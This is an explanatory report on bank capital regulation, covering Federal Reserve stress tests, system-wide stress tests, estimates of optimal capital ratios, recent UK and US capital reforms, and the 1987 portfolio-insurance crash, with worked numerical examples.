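Stricter bank rules may have pushed some of this risk outside the banks. The Financial Stability Board suggests that the reforms after 2008 made bank lending relatively more expensive, which would have helped non-banks grow. But non-banks also grew because share and bond prices rose and ageing populations saved more, so it is hard to know how much lending moved because of the rules.

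## What yearly and system-wide stress tests reveal, 2011 to 2026

The stress test of 2009 was an emergency measure, but the Federal Reserve has run one every year since 2011. A yearly test was supposed to find weak banks earlier, while they could still raise money. Fed governor Cook (2026) says in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that it has let supervisors warn banks about problems well before they became dangerous.

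Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, describes how the test developed. Michael Barr worked at the US Treasury during the 2009 test and took charge of bank supervision at the Fed in 2022, so he is partly defending his own work. In the early years, the Fed could reject a bank's capital plan and restrict its dividends if the bank did badly in the test or planned poorly. The Fed also stopped relying on the banks to estimate most of their losses, and now runs its own models on detailed data that the banks supply.

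Unemployment in the scenario normally peaks at 10% or more, so the assumed rise is largest when unemployment is low. That is also when borrowers look safest and banks are most tempted to lend too much.

### The stress capital buffer

Since 2020 the Fed has used the test to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. It takes the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio during the scenario and adds a year of planned dividends. The sum is the bank's stress capital buffer, which can't be lower than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, the same size as Basel III's conservation buffer.

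The ratio of the invented bank in the section on crisis tests fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. If the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 5.2%. With the 4.5% minimum, it needs a CET1 ratio of 9.7%, plus any G-SIB surcharge. A bank that starts at 9.7%, loses 4.7 points in a recession and pays out 0.5 points would end at exactly the minimum.

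A worse result now means a larger required capital buffer rather than a failed test. The requirement can change a lot from year to year. If the next test showed a drop of 3.7 points, the invented bank would need 6 less capital on its risk-weighted assets of 600, even if its business had barely changed.

Barr gives the test much of the credit for the rise in large banks' common equity, from about 5% of risk-weighted assets at the time of the financial crisis to 12% or more. The test probably helped, but Basel III came in over the same years and would have raised the ratio anyway, so the rise doesn't show how much the test added.

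The evidence is clearer that banks adapted to the test itself. In the late 2010s some of them bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and at some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars. But a contract that lasts a few months is of little use in a two-year recession, because the bank would have to keep buying new ones at prices that would soar as the economy got worse. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

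### Secret or published models

In December 2024 several bank trade associations sued the Fed to make it publish drafts of its models and scenarios for comment before using them to set capital requirements. They also complained of volatile and sometimes unjust results, according to Hintze (2026).

The banks have a reasonable point about fairness, because if a model overstates the losses on some type of loan, a bank may need billions of dollars more capital and have no way to show the mistake. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, takes a similar view and argues that public comments will help the Fed find errors in its models. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that she was disappointed that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

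Unpredictable requirements are also expensive, because a bank that doesn't know next year's buffer keeps some extra capital in case the buffer goes up. Bankers see this as waste, while Barr sees it as useful protection. The behaviour of American banks close to their buffers in 2020 partly supports his view.

Barr's main objection is that banks would build their portfolios around a published model. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a severe recession, but the Fed's model predicts 8% for one and 5% for the other. A bank that moves $100 million from the first kind to the second cuts its projected losses by $3 million and gets a smaller required buffer, although it is just as risky as before. If thirty banks do this, they also all become more exposed to the same kind of loan, whose losses the model underestimates.

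*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) warns of a "model monoculture". Banks that can look up the Fed's answer have less reason to pay for their own risk models, so fewer people would be able to notice what the Fed had missed. Academics gave a similar warning about value-at-risk in 2001, except that the shared model would now belong to the supervisor.

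He also expects the comments to be one-sided, because banks have reason to complain about a model that overstates their losses but not to point out one that understates them. If the Fed corrects only the errors that people report, its models will get milder over time. And because it would have to consult the public on every material change, it would be slow to respond to new products. Barr's example is the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose published model went out of date. The comparison isn't exact, since the Fed would review its models regularly, but it shows how far a published test can drift from the risks it is meant to measure.

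But secrecy may protect the test less than Barr suggests. The Fed already described its methods every year and phased in important changes over two years. Banks also see their own results, so they can work out roughly which assets have low projected losses. Macro hedges worked without full disclosure because everyone knew the scenario would be a deep recession. Publishing the equations lets banks tailor their portfolios to the test more easily and precisely, but nobody has measured by how much. The Fed acknowledged in its 2025 proposal that gaming would increase but, according to Barr, did not try to estimate the effect on capital.

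### Milder models

In October 2025 the Fed published its models for comment and proposed changes to them. The dispute over these changes is partly separate from the dispute over disclosure, because a model can be too mild whether or not it is public.

Barr calculated that the new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. One change was to stop varying mortgage losses by region. Regional differences can change losses even when the average fall in house prices is the same. Suppose houses worth 100 each have loans of 80 against them. If prices fall by 15% everywhere, each house is worth 85 and still covers its loan. If prices fall by 30% in half the country and not at all in the other half, a lender that has to sell a house in the half where prices fell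 is 10 short.

The Fed said a new model of bank revenue would largely offset the milder loss models. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model was to use estimates from the banking industry, which banks would have a reason to make optimistic.

### The 2026 test

The Fed tested 32 banks in 2026 but decided in advance that the results would not change their capital requirements. The existing buffers stay in place until 2027, when the Fed can use models that reflect public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) explains that he voted against the freeze because it left the buffers based on outdated information about the banks.

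The scenario was a severe global recession in which American unemployment rose by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. Banks with large trading or custody businesses also had to absorb the sudden default of their largest counterparty, and banks with large trading operations faced a separate market shock.

The banks lost more than $708 billion on loans in this scenario, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property (Federal Reserve, 2026). But they earned enough to cover most of the losses, so their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points and all 32 stayed above the minimum. According to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026), this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform. A bank whose ratio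 fell by that average amount would get the minimum buffer of 2.5% unless its planned dividends exceeded 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets.

The Fed called the test similar in severity to the one before. Barr disagreed, saying the Fed had made several changes that weakened the models and none that would have kept them realistic. The published totals don't show who is right, because the banks' condition, the scenario and some of the models all changed at once. The Fed attributes the results to banks' higher recent profits and to a smaller fall in interest rates in the scenario, which left banks with more interest income.

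Interest rates still fell in the scenario, so it would again have missed losses like Silicon Valley Bank's. Under Barr, the Fed did try other scenarios, including one with stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy), but these did not affect capital requirements.

After the results, the large banks paid shareholders more in dividends and share buybacks than the 2019 record, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

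### The rules of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, the Fed voted six to one to adopt two final rules, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules were much like the 2025 proposals. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* sets out the main provisions.

Under the first rule, the Fed will ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. The rule also finalizes the models for the 2027 test, revises the guidelines for writing scenarios and changes some dates in the yearly timetable.

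Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and each bank's result will use the shock that causes it larger losses. This makes the test harder to game. Suppose a position gains 4 in the first shock and loses 6 in the second. With only the first shock, the position would have reduced the bank's projected losses, but now the bank's result may include the loss of 6. A bank could still look for positions that do well in both shocks, but these should be harder to find.

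The second rule changes the stress capital buffer. From 2028 the Fed will average a bank's two latest results, if the bank took part in both tests. It is waiting until then so that both results come from models that the public has had a chance to comment on. An invented bank has one unusually bad result in the third year:

| Year | Buffer based on the latest test | Buffer based on the last two tests |
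|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | – |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The largest change from one year to the next falls from two percentage points to one. The Fed expects its combined changes to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about 50%, and it seems that averaging two years' results could do this by itself. Consecutive averages share one test, so the buffer changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If the results vary at random around a steady level, that halves the typical change.

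The drawback is that some changes reflect real changes in risk. If the bank became riskier in the third year and stayed that way, it would have a buffer of only 4% for a year when it needed 5%. A bank that became safer would wait a year for the full benefit.

The Fed does not expect the rules to materially change total capital requirements. Bowman argued that the rules keep the test strong by making it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk, and that the public can be more confident that requirements reflect the risks banks take. Two industry groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, welcomed the rules and said banks would be able to plan their capital more carefully.

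Barr cast the dissenting vote on the rules. He said they would considerably weaken the test and leave the Fed depending on one that was no longer credible and could no longer show whether the largest banks had enough capital. He had also opposed the Fed's capital proposals of March 2026, partly because of their effect combined with that of the changes to the test (Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*).

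### Testing without setting capital

Barr would rather separate the test from capital requirements. The Fed would set the buffers by regulation, at 2.5% for most non-G-SIBs and higher for G-SIBs that trade a lot. He argues that the Fed would then have no legal reason to publish its models for comment, and could change them quickly, run several scenarios and still publish each bank's results. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions.

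This would remove most of the reason to game the test. It would also stop buffers from swinging from year to year. But a fixed buffer would be the same for banks with very different loans, which is the problem that risk-sensitive rules were meant to solve. The change would also depend on supervisors acting on what they found, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to do in time, whereas the present link to capital works automatically.

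### When every firm reacts

A bank-by-bank test leaves out the reactions of other firms, whoever owns the models. The American test includes the default of each bank's largest counterparty, but the Fed calculates each bank's result separately and does not include the extra losses that would follow if several large banks were in trouble at once. Barr gives this omission as a reason to make cautious assumptions elsewhere in the test, since they partly compensate for it.

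Suppose five pension funds each need 10 in cash after bond prices fall. Each plans to borrow the money from dealers, using its bonds as collateral, and passes its own stress test on that basis. But the dealers have losses too and will lend only another 20 in total. The funds are 30 short, so they have to sell bonds, and prices fall again. Testing one fund at a time would miss this shortfall, because each fund's plan would work if the other four weren't also trying to borrow.

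Authorities use system-wide stress tests to look for such conflicts, asking banks, funds, insurers and clearing houses what each would do in the same shock. The Banque de France and Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a staff report to the G7, reviews the exercises so far.

Between June 2023 and November 2024, the Bank of England ran the first of the two exercises that the report covers in most detail. It used records of trades, repos and derivatives to identify the firms that mattered most in sterling bond markets. It then chose a ten-day market shock that would force most of them to raise cash or rebuild their capital. No single price moved more than it had in some past ten-day period. The scenario also included the failure of a medium-sized hedge fund, which strongly influenced how the banks said they would respond.

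Participants generally expected to be able to borrow more in the repo market than they could. They also overestimated how much extra margin the clearing houses would ask for. Overestimating margin is fairly harmless because it leads a firm to prepare too much cash, but expecting too much repo borrowing is dangerous because the firm finds out only in the crisis that it has to sell assets.

This finding is valuable, and a bank-by-bank test would be unlikely to produce it. The Bank used it to support a discussion paper on central clearing for gilt repos. Some participants also changed their assumptions about how their counterparties would behave and began to estimate their cash and collateral needs together. They are plausibly better prepared as a result, but they reported these improvements themselves, and no crisis has yet tested them.

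French authorities began a similar exercise in October 2025. They designed a shock severe enough to happen only once in a thousand ten-day periods, and gave no explanation for it. Firms saw only market prices, as they might in the first days of a real panic, and had to report their cash and margin payments day by day. The British approach is better for studying a particular danger, such as a failed hedge fund, but the French approach gives firms less chance to guess which answers the authorities want.

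### Asking firms or modelling them

Both exercises relied on firms to say what they would do, and firms may not know. Taking part had no supervisory consequences, which encouraged honest answers but gave firms less reason to check them carefully. Foreign firms that are important in a market may not take part. The British exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, too long to help in a fast-moving crisis.

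Authorities can get results much faster by modelling firms' reactions themselves. The ECB, for example, used a model to estimate how banks and non-banks would respond to the banks' results from the 2025 EU-wide test. Many such models simulate losses spreading through loans and shared investments, round after round, until no further losses occur.

The weakest part of these models is often the estimate of how forced sales affect prices. Modellers base it on ordinary trading, where sales are small, and then apply it to sales that may be many times larger. They usually assume that someone outside the model has enough money to buy whatever the troubled firms sell. That is reasonable in a model of one industry, but a system-wide model is supposed to include most of the possible buyers. Modellers also tend to assume that similar firms all behave like the average one, which hides the few that would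 panic.

Each method can be used to correct the other. After its exercise, the Bank of England built models of how individual firms would trade, covering six groups that included pension funds, dealers and clearing houses. Fund managers had said that investors withdraw money because they need cash, are rebalancing their portfolios or have seen a fund do badly, so the Bank included all three reasons in its models.

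One official aim of its next exercise, on private markets, is to collect data that the authorities lack.

### Starting from the loss

All these tests begin with a scenario the authorities have chosen, so they can miss a danger nobody thought of. A reverse stress test starts from a loss and works backward to what would cause it. The ECB used this approach in its 2026 test.

Suppose the invented bank, with risk-weighted assets of 600, must find out what could lower its capital ratio by three percentage points, a loss of 18. An ordinary recession could do it, but the bank might also discover that it has company loans worth 60 to firms that ship their goods through the same strait. If the strait closed and 30% of that lending became worthless, the bank would lose 18 even if unemployment and house prices didn't change. A standard scenario would treat these loans like any other company loans.

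A bank can't easily arrange its portfolio to do well in a reverse test, because the test has no fixed scenario to prepare for. The bank also has to study its own business instead of copying the supervisor's model. Supervisors can then compare the banks' answers. If many banks name the same strait or software supplier, the supervisors have found a common exposure that no single bank could have seen.

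The results are less useful for setting capital because each bank reaches the same loss through a different scenario, and someone still has to judge how likely each scenario is. A bank may also prefer to report a far-fetched disaster over a likelier one that would raise questions about how it is run.

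## How much capital is enough

More capital makes a bank safer, but it can also make its loans more expensive. Economists who try to find the best capital ratio usually look for the point at which a little more capital would cost the economy as much through more expensive loans as it would save by preventing crises. Their estimates range from under 9% of risk-weighted assets to 60%.

### What extra capital costs

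Shareholders want a higher return than depositors because they lose money first. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, capital of 5 and debt of 95. It pays 4% on the debt and its shareholders expect 12%, so its funding costs 4.4 a year. If it had to double its capital to 10 and shareholders still expected 12%, its funding would cost 4.8. To cover the increase, it would have to charge borrowers 0.4 percentage points more.

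But the shares would also be safer, because any loss on the bank's assets would wipe out half as much of each dollar shareholders had invested. If they accept half the extra return for half the risk, they will settle for 8%, and the bank's funding will cost 4.4% again. Economists call this the Modigliani-Miller offset. It is usually partial, because interest is tax-deductible and insured depositors accept low rates however risky the bank is. If the offset removed half of the increase in funding costs, borrowers would pay 0.2 percentage points more.

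In 2015 the Bank of England assumed that equity would cost banks about 10 percentage points more than debt in the long run. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) concludes that this gap may have narrowed, since interest rates on debt have risen while the cost of equity is about the same. It also cites research suggesting that when banks hold more capital, the returns investors require fall by more than the Bank had assumed, which offsets more of the cost of the extra equity. Both findings suggest that capital costs banks less than previously thought, but the estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the cost of equity directly.

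The cost also depends on how quickly banks have to adjust. A bank with capital of 60 and risk-weighted assets of 600 has a ratio of 10%. To reach 12%, it can raise its capital to 72 or cut its risk-weighted assets to 500. If it has several profitable years, it can build the capital from retained earnings. If it has a few months and investors are nervous, it will probably cut lending. A requirement that is harmless in the long run could therefore do damage if regulators introduced it suddenly in a recession.

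### What extra capital buys

The large banks that failed in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 had started with lower leverage ratios than those that survived. This doesn't prove that capital saved the survivors, because cautious managers may choose both more capital and safer loans. The American lending data from 2020, in which banks close to their buffers cut loans to smaller companies, are better evidence of cause and effect.

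The Bank of England sees a similar contrast between two crises in Britain. After 2007, banks made the recession worse by cutting lending, but in the pandemic they kept lending to companies and let homeowners postpone mortgage payments. They had much more capital the second time, but also far more help from the government and the central bank, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of capital than the loan data are.

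The value of preventing a crisis depends mostly on how long the damage lasts. If a crisis lowers GDP by 5% for two years, it costs about 10% of one year's GDP. If GDP stays 5% lower forever, and economists discount future losses at 5% a year, the cost is a whole year's GDP. The Bank's review cites several recent studies, including work by Romer and Romer and by Calomiris and Jaremski, which found that the losses last a long time, in some cases decades.

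The Bank estimated in 2015 that a crisis costs just under half a year's GDP. On that basis, it calculates that the increase in British capital requirements since before the 2007–2008 crisis is worth about £15 billion a year, or more than £500 per household. This figure comes from a model and depends on how much extra bank capital reduces the probability of a crisis in that model.

### Finding the best ratio

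The next table shows how such a calculation works, using invented numbers. In this example, a crisis costs half a year's GDP. The chance of one in any year is 2.4% when banks have capital of 8%, and it halves with every two percentage points of extra capital. Each extra point costs 0.05% of GDP a year, because loans become more expensive and companies invest less.

| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Expected loss from crises (% of GDP) | Cost of dearer credit (% of GDP) | Total cost (% of GDP) |
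|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4% | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 12% | 0.6% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 14% | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 16% | 0.15% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 18% | 0.08% | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The total cost is lowest at a capital ratio of 14%. A ratio four points too low adds 0.25% of GDP to the yearly cost, while a ratio four points too high adds only 0.09%. The Bank of England's curve has a similar shape, with costs that rise steeply once capital falls below the best range. A regulator who is unsure of the right ratio therefore has a reason to choose a somewhat higher one.

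Small changes to the assumptions can change the best capital ratio substantially. If a crisis costs a full year's GDP, the best ratio is 16%. If the chance of a crisis also halves only with every four percentage points of extra capital, the best ratio is 20%. If extra capital also raises the cost of credit by only half as much as originally assumed, it is 24%. If a crisis instead costs a quarter of a year's GDP and all the other original assumptions hold, 12% is enough.

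### Why the estimates differ so much

Bank of England staff reviewed more than 70 studies published since 2015 and found 14 that estimated the best capital ratio. They converted the results to CET1 where they could. Mendicino and colleagues estimated 9.4% to 10.2% for the euro area, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis 22% for the United States, and Almenberg and colleagues 25% to 60% for Sweden. These are shares of risk-weighted assets, so at a bank whose risk weights average 40%, even the 60% estimate would mean capital of 24% of total assets.

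The method explains part of the difference. The Bank's review includes five estimates from models of a whole economy, in which households, companies and banks all plan ahead, and none is above 16%. The Bank's staff warn that these models often assume that shocks follow a bell curve and that everyone in a group behaves like the average member, which makes extreme events look rarer than they are. That is a serious weakness in a calculation about crises, so these low estimates probably deserve less weight.

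The other studies rely more directly on past crises. They disagree mainly about how much a crisis costs and whether other reforms have already made one less likely. The cost of capital seems to explain less of the disagreement. Almenberg and colleagues are among those who found capital expensive, but their estimate of how much capital is enough is still the highest, because they also found crises very costly.

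Past crises provide little data for estimating any of these numbers. A rich country might have two or three crises in a century, and most happened when banks had far less capital than they do now. To estimate what happens at a capital ratio of 20%, economists have to extrapolate well beyond the data.

### The case for much more capital

The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig are the best-known advocates of much higher capital requirements. A central part of their argument is that a cost to banks is not always a cost to society. If a bank replaces debt with equity, it has less interest to deduct and pays more tax. That money moves from its shareholders to the government.

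The same applies to guarantees. Suppose a bank can borrow at 4% because its lenders expect a rescue, and would otherwise have to pay 4.3%. On debt of 95, the expected rescue saves it almost 0.3 a year, and taxpayers carry the risk. With much more capital, the bank would need less debt and lose some of the subsidy. Its loans might become more expensive, but only because borrowers had been sharing a subsidy that taxpayers paid for. A study that counts the whole increase in loan rates as a loss to the economy will recommend too little capital.

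One reply is that deposits are useful because people use them as money, and a bank that gets more of its funding from shareholders may supply fewer of them. This is a drawback, but probably a small one at the ratios under discussion, since a bank with capital equal to 20% of its total assets could still fund most of the rest with deposits.

Other reforms can partly substitute for capital. The Bank of England concluded in 2015 that a credible way to wind up a failed bank would lower the best Tier 1 ratio by about five percentage points, or £95 billion of capital for the large British banks at the time. It has since cited a 2021 evaluation by the Financial Stability Board to support the view that such arrangements make crises rarer and less costly.

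The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) reports that this was one of the main disagreements among those who commented on the Bank's assessment. Some respondents objected that in recent banking crises abroad, authorities had intervened heavily outside the formal process. Others answered that the process was now fully in place and much more credible than before. The sale of Credit Suisse fits the objection well. The Bank's own example of success is the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, which was tiny compared with a G-SIB. No authority has yet used the full procedure on a G-SIB, so five percentage points is a large reduction to base on it.

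### The case for less

Those who want lower requirements can point out that British banks got through the pandemic, the energy shock of 2022 and the bank failures of 2023, and passed the Bank of England's stress tests. Banks also argue that different parts of the rules count the same risk more than once. If higher capital requirements raise the cost of loans, lowering them should help companies invest.

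Survival is weaker evidence than it looks because there was public support in most of these shocks. The argument about double counting is better because it concerns a mistake in the rules rather than how much risk to accept, but it only justifies removing the overlap.

The claim about lending depends partly on whether banks are short of capital now. The Bank of England found no evidence that they were restricting loans to protect their capital ratios. British banks had CET1 about two percentage points above their requirements in late 2025, and the largest had paid out about £90 billion to shareholders over three years. A bank in that position doesn't need a lower requirement to make another good loan. If its requirement were lowered, it might cut its lending rates a little or, as some respondents predicted, pay larger dividends.

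### Lending outside the banks

Some respondents also argued that capital requirements had pushed lending towards non-banks, which supervisors know less about. American regulators share this worry, and they intended their March 2026 proposals to reduce the incentives that lead lending to "migrate outside of the regulated banking sector" (quoted in Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*).

British data support the claim only in part. Between 2003 and 2007, an average of 43% of companies' debt came from bond markets and other non-bank sources, and by 2015 the share was over 55%. It has hardly changed since, even though banks were still phasing in the new rules for years. The timing suggests that the crisis itself contributed a lot to the shift, because banks were repairing their finances and would have lent less under almost any rules. Banks still provide about 85% of lending to households.

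The shift isn't always dangerous. Suppose a private credit fund lends a company 100, using 60 from its investors and 40 borrowed from a bank. If the loan loses 30, the investors bear the whole loss and the bank is repaid in full. If the bank had made the loan itself, it would have lost the 30. As the Bank of England points out, some non-banks are better suited to risky lending because of how they fund themselves.

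If the fund has only 10 from investors and borrows 90, the same loss costs the bank 20. The risk then returns to the bank in a form that is harder to see. A few large British and American banks provide most of the lending to non-banks that operate in Britain, so trouble at several funds could hurt the same banks at once. Lower capital requirements might bring some loans back to the banks, but they wouldn't limit how much the funds borrow. The minimum standard that Britain set for LDI funds after 2022 addresses that borrowing more directly.

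### The British review

In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for system-wide Tier 1 capital from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. The old figure consisted of an underlying 11%, about 2.5 points for risks that the risk weights miss, and half a point for the countercyclical buffer. The new figure includes the buffer in the 11% and adds only 2 points for the missed risks, because the final part of Basel III should improve the weights.

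The committee still thinks the best underlying ratio is between 10% and 14%, and it has chosen a number near the bottom of that range. All 14 estimates in the literature review are consistent with that number or higher than it. The committee defends its choice by citing the new arrangements for failed banks, better supervision and its willingness to cut the countercyclical buffer in a crisis.

It also mentions that average risk weights have fallen by 7.5 percentage points since the start of 2016. This seems a weak reason to lower the ratio, because the fall in risk weights already reduces the capital that the same ratio requires, in this case by about £60 billion. If the weights are right, the requirement has adjusted by itself, and if they are too low, the ratio should go up.

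Falling risk weights also made the leverage ratio the stricter rule for three of the seven largest banks. In July 2026 the committee proposed to loosen it. A bank that lends only in Britain, with a systemic buffer of 1% and a countercyclical buffer of 2%, must currently hold capital equal to 3.25% of its exposures plus 35% of each buffer, or 4.3% in total. Under the proposal, it would need 3% plus half of the systemic buffer and a new general buffer of 0.25%, or 3.75% in total. For large banks as a group, the Bank expects the requirement to fall by about 0.2 percentage points, after allowing for what its stress test requires.

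The proposal partly corrects a mismatch that arose in 2019, when the committee raised the normal level of the countercyclical buffer. Regulators lowered other risk-weighted requirements to compensate but, by oversight or by choice, did not do the same for leverage requirements. The proposal would also let the authorities release more of the requirement in a crisis. In the longer term, the committee wants a single buffer that banks can use without automatic limits on dividends, which might reduce the reluctance to use buffers that they showed in 2020.

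In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, asked the Financial Policy Committee to deliver its reforms as fast as possible and said he expected further proposals, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026). UK Finance, the banks' trade body, proposed changes that it said would allow £250 billion of new loans even if half the freed capital went to shareholders, newmoney's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας* reports.

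The committee completed its review on November 26 with a smaller cut to Pillar 2A, an extra requirement that supervisors set for each bank to cover risks the standard weights miss, such as having most of its loans in one country. Recent stress tests had not shown that banks with more domestic lending were more exposed to a recession. The requirement would fall by 0.6 percentage points for the largest banks that focus on Britain and by 0.3 points for major banks overall, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*. With the earlier proposals, the total reduction is about half a point, which the committee equates with £175 billion of lending capacity.

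That figure is the amount banks could lend, but they may use the money in other ways. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists dividends and share buybacks alongside loans. The changes are not yet in force, since the regulators plan to consult on the details in early 2027.

The committee rejected the banks' request to lower the normal level of the countercyclical buffer, and warned that deeper cuts would endanger long-term growth by making the banking system more likely to amplify shocks. On the same day, the Bank of England reported a higher risk that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble together. The timing was somewhat awkward, but the report doesn't contradict the cut, because the benchmark is meant for normal times.

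### The American rules

American regulators began by loosening the extra leverage-ratio requirement for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies finalised the change in November 2025, and banks could adopt it from January 2026. The capital requirement for deposit-taking subsidiaries is now capped at 4% of their exposures, including an add-on of up to 1%. The requirement for parent companies falls by less than 2%, according to Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026).

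The regulators wanted to make it easier for banks to trade Treasury bonds. The change should give dealers more room to trade them in a crisis like March 2020. But a bank can also use that room to buy other assets in calm times, which would leave less of it for a crisis.

On March 19, 2026, the agencies proposed three broader changes. The largest banks would calculate their risk-weighted assets once, by a standard method, instead of twice. Smaller banks would get new risk weights for ordinary lending. The Federal Reserve would set G-SIB surcharges in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. This would make window dressing less rewarding, because a slightly lower score would reduce a bank's required capital by much less.

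Fed staff estimated that CET1 requirements would fall by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a large bank that now needs a ratio of 11% would need about 10.5% if its risk-weighted assets stayed the same.

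Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) puts the reduction in required capital for the largest banks at about $42.1 billion, including the effects of the new leverage rule and the stress test reforms. The results vary so much between G-SIBs that some would probably need more capital than before. For example, banks that trade a lot would have higher risk-weighted assets because the proposal raises those for market risk by about 20%.

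One provision, a response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, would require large regional banks to count unrealised gains and losses on some of their securities in their capital, after a five-year transition. The rule would have addressed only part of that bank's problem, because it applies mainly to securities that a bank might sell, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's securities were not of that kind.

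Michelle Bowman, who led the work at the Federal Reserve, argued that the reforms after the 2007–2008 crisis had been necessary but that some requirements for low-risk activities were too high. Michael Barr cast the Fed board's only vote against the proposals. He objected partly to their combined effect with the changes to the stress test. The official estimate includes those changes, but only as the Fed measures them. If Barr is right that the Fed's new models are too mild, the cut could be much larger than $42 billion.

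Under Barr, the agencies had proposed in 2023 to raise requirements by 16% for the banks affected. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for G-SIBs, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). All these plans were meant to put the same 2017 international agreement into American law. Research on optimal capital changed far less than the plans did in three years, so the swing probably reflects who was in charge and how hard the banks lobbied more than new evidence.

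The March proposals were still not final on December 1, 2026, when Bowman told a House committee that she expected the Fed to complete them shortly. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported the next day that they should be final before the end of the year, and that bankers no longer expected major changes.

Banks were still asking for a few changes to the proposal. It would require them to hold capital against 10% of the unused credit lines that they can cancel at any time, such as those on credit cards. They now need none for these lines, and they say the change could make them offer less credit. The regulators reply that banks may not cancel the lines in a crisis. The banks' guarantees to conduits before 2007 are a reason to take that reply seriously.

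The campaign group Better Markets has also sued, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the rules. In November, the Fed asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

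## Automated trading, from portfolio insurance to AI agents

Capital rules take years to write, but a faulty trading program can use up a firm's capital within an hour. Exchanges and regulators have therefore added controls that act on orders instead of balance sheets, most of them just after an automated strategy had gone wrong.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s, many pension funds used a trading rule called portfolio insurance to limit their losses on shares. As prices fell, a computer model calculated how many shares the fund should sell so that it would hold almost none by the time its value fell to a chosen minimum.

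Suppose a fund has 100 and wants to keep at least 90. One simple version of the rule is to hold five times the difference, or 50, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth 95 and the difference is 5, so the fund should now hold 25 in shares. It still has 45, so it must sell 20. In practice, most funds sold stock index futures instead, which were cheaper and faster to trade than shares.

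Portfolio insurance works for one fund as long as others are willing to buy. By October 1987 it covered shares worth $60 billion to $90 billion, according to the Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for the US president. Prices fell by about 10% in the three days to Friday, October 16. Under their models, the insured funds should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion, so most of the selling was still to come. On Monday they sold almost $2 billion of shares and about $4 billion of futures, which was over 40% of futures volume excluding market makers' own trades. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

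Portfolio insurance can't be the whole explanation, because shares fell steeply that month in almost every large market, including those where hardly anyone used it. The economist Richard Roll found that the American fall was among the smaller ones. But portfolio insurance played a large part in the American selling, so it may well have made the crash there worse.

Sanford Grossman, another economist, pointed out that other traders could not see how many investors planned to sell if prices fell. If the funds had bought options for protection, the price of options would have risen and shown them. Instead, the funds relied on computerised rules, which affected no price until the selling began. "An Academic Response to Basel II" (2001) raised a similar concern about banks' risk models.

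In 1988 American exchanges agreed to stop trading in all shares after a very large fall. Except near the end of the day, trading now halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. The halts give buyers time to find cash and to learn how much others need to sell, which nobody knew during the 1987 crash.

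### Similar funds in August 2007

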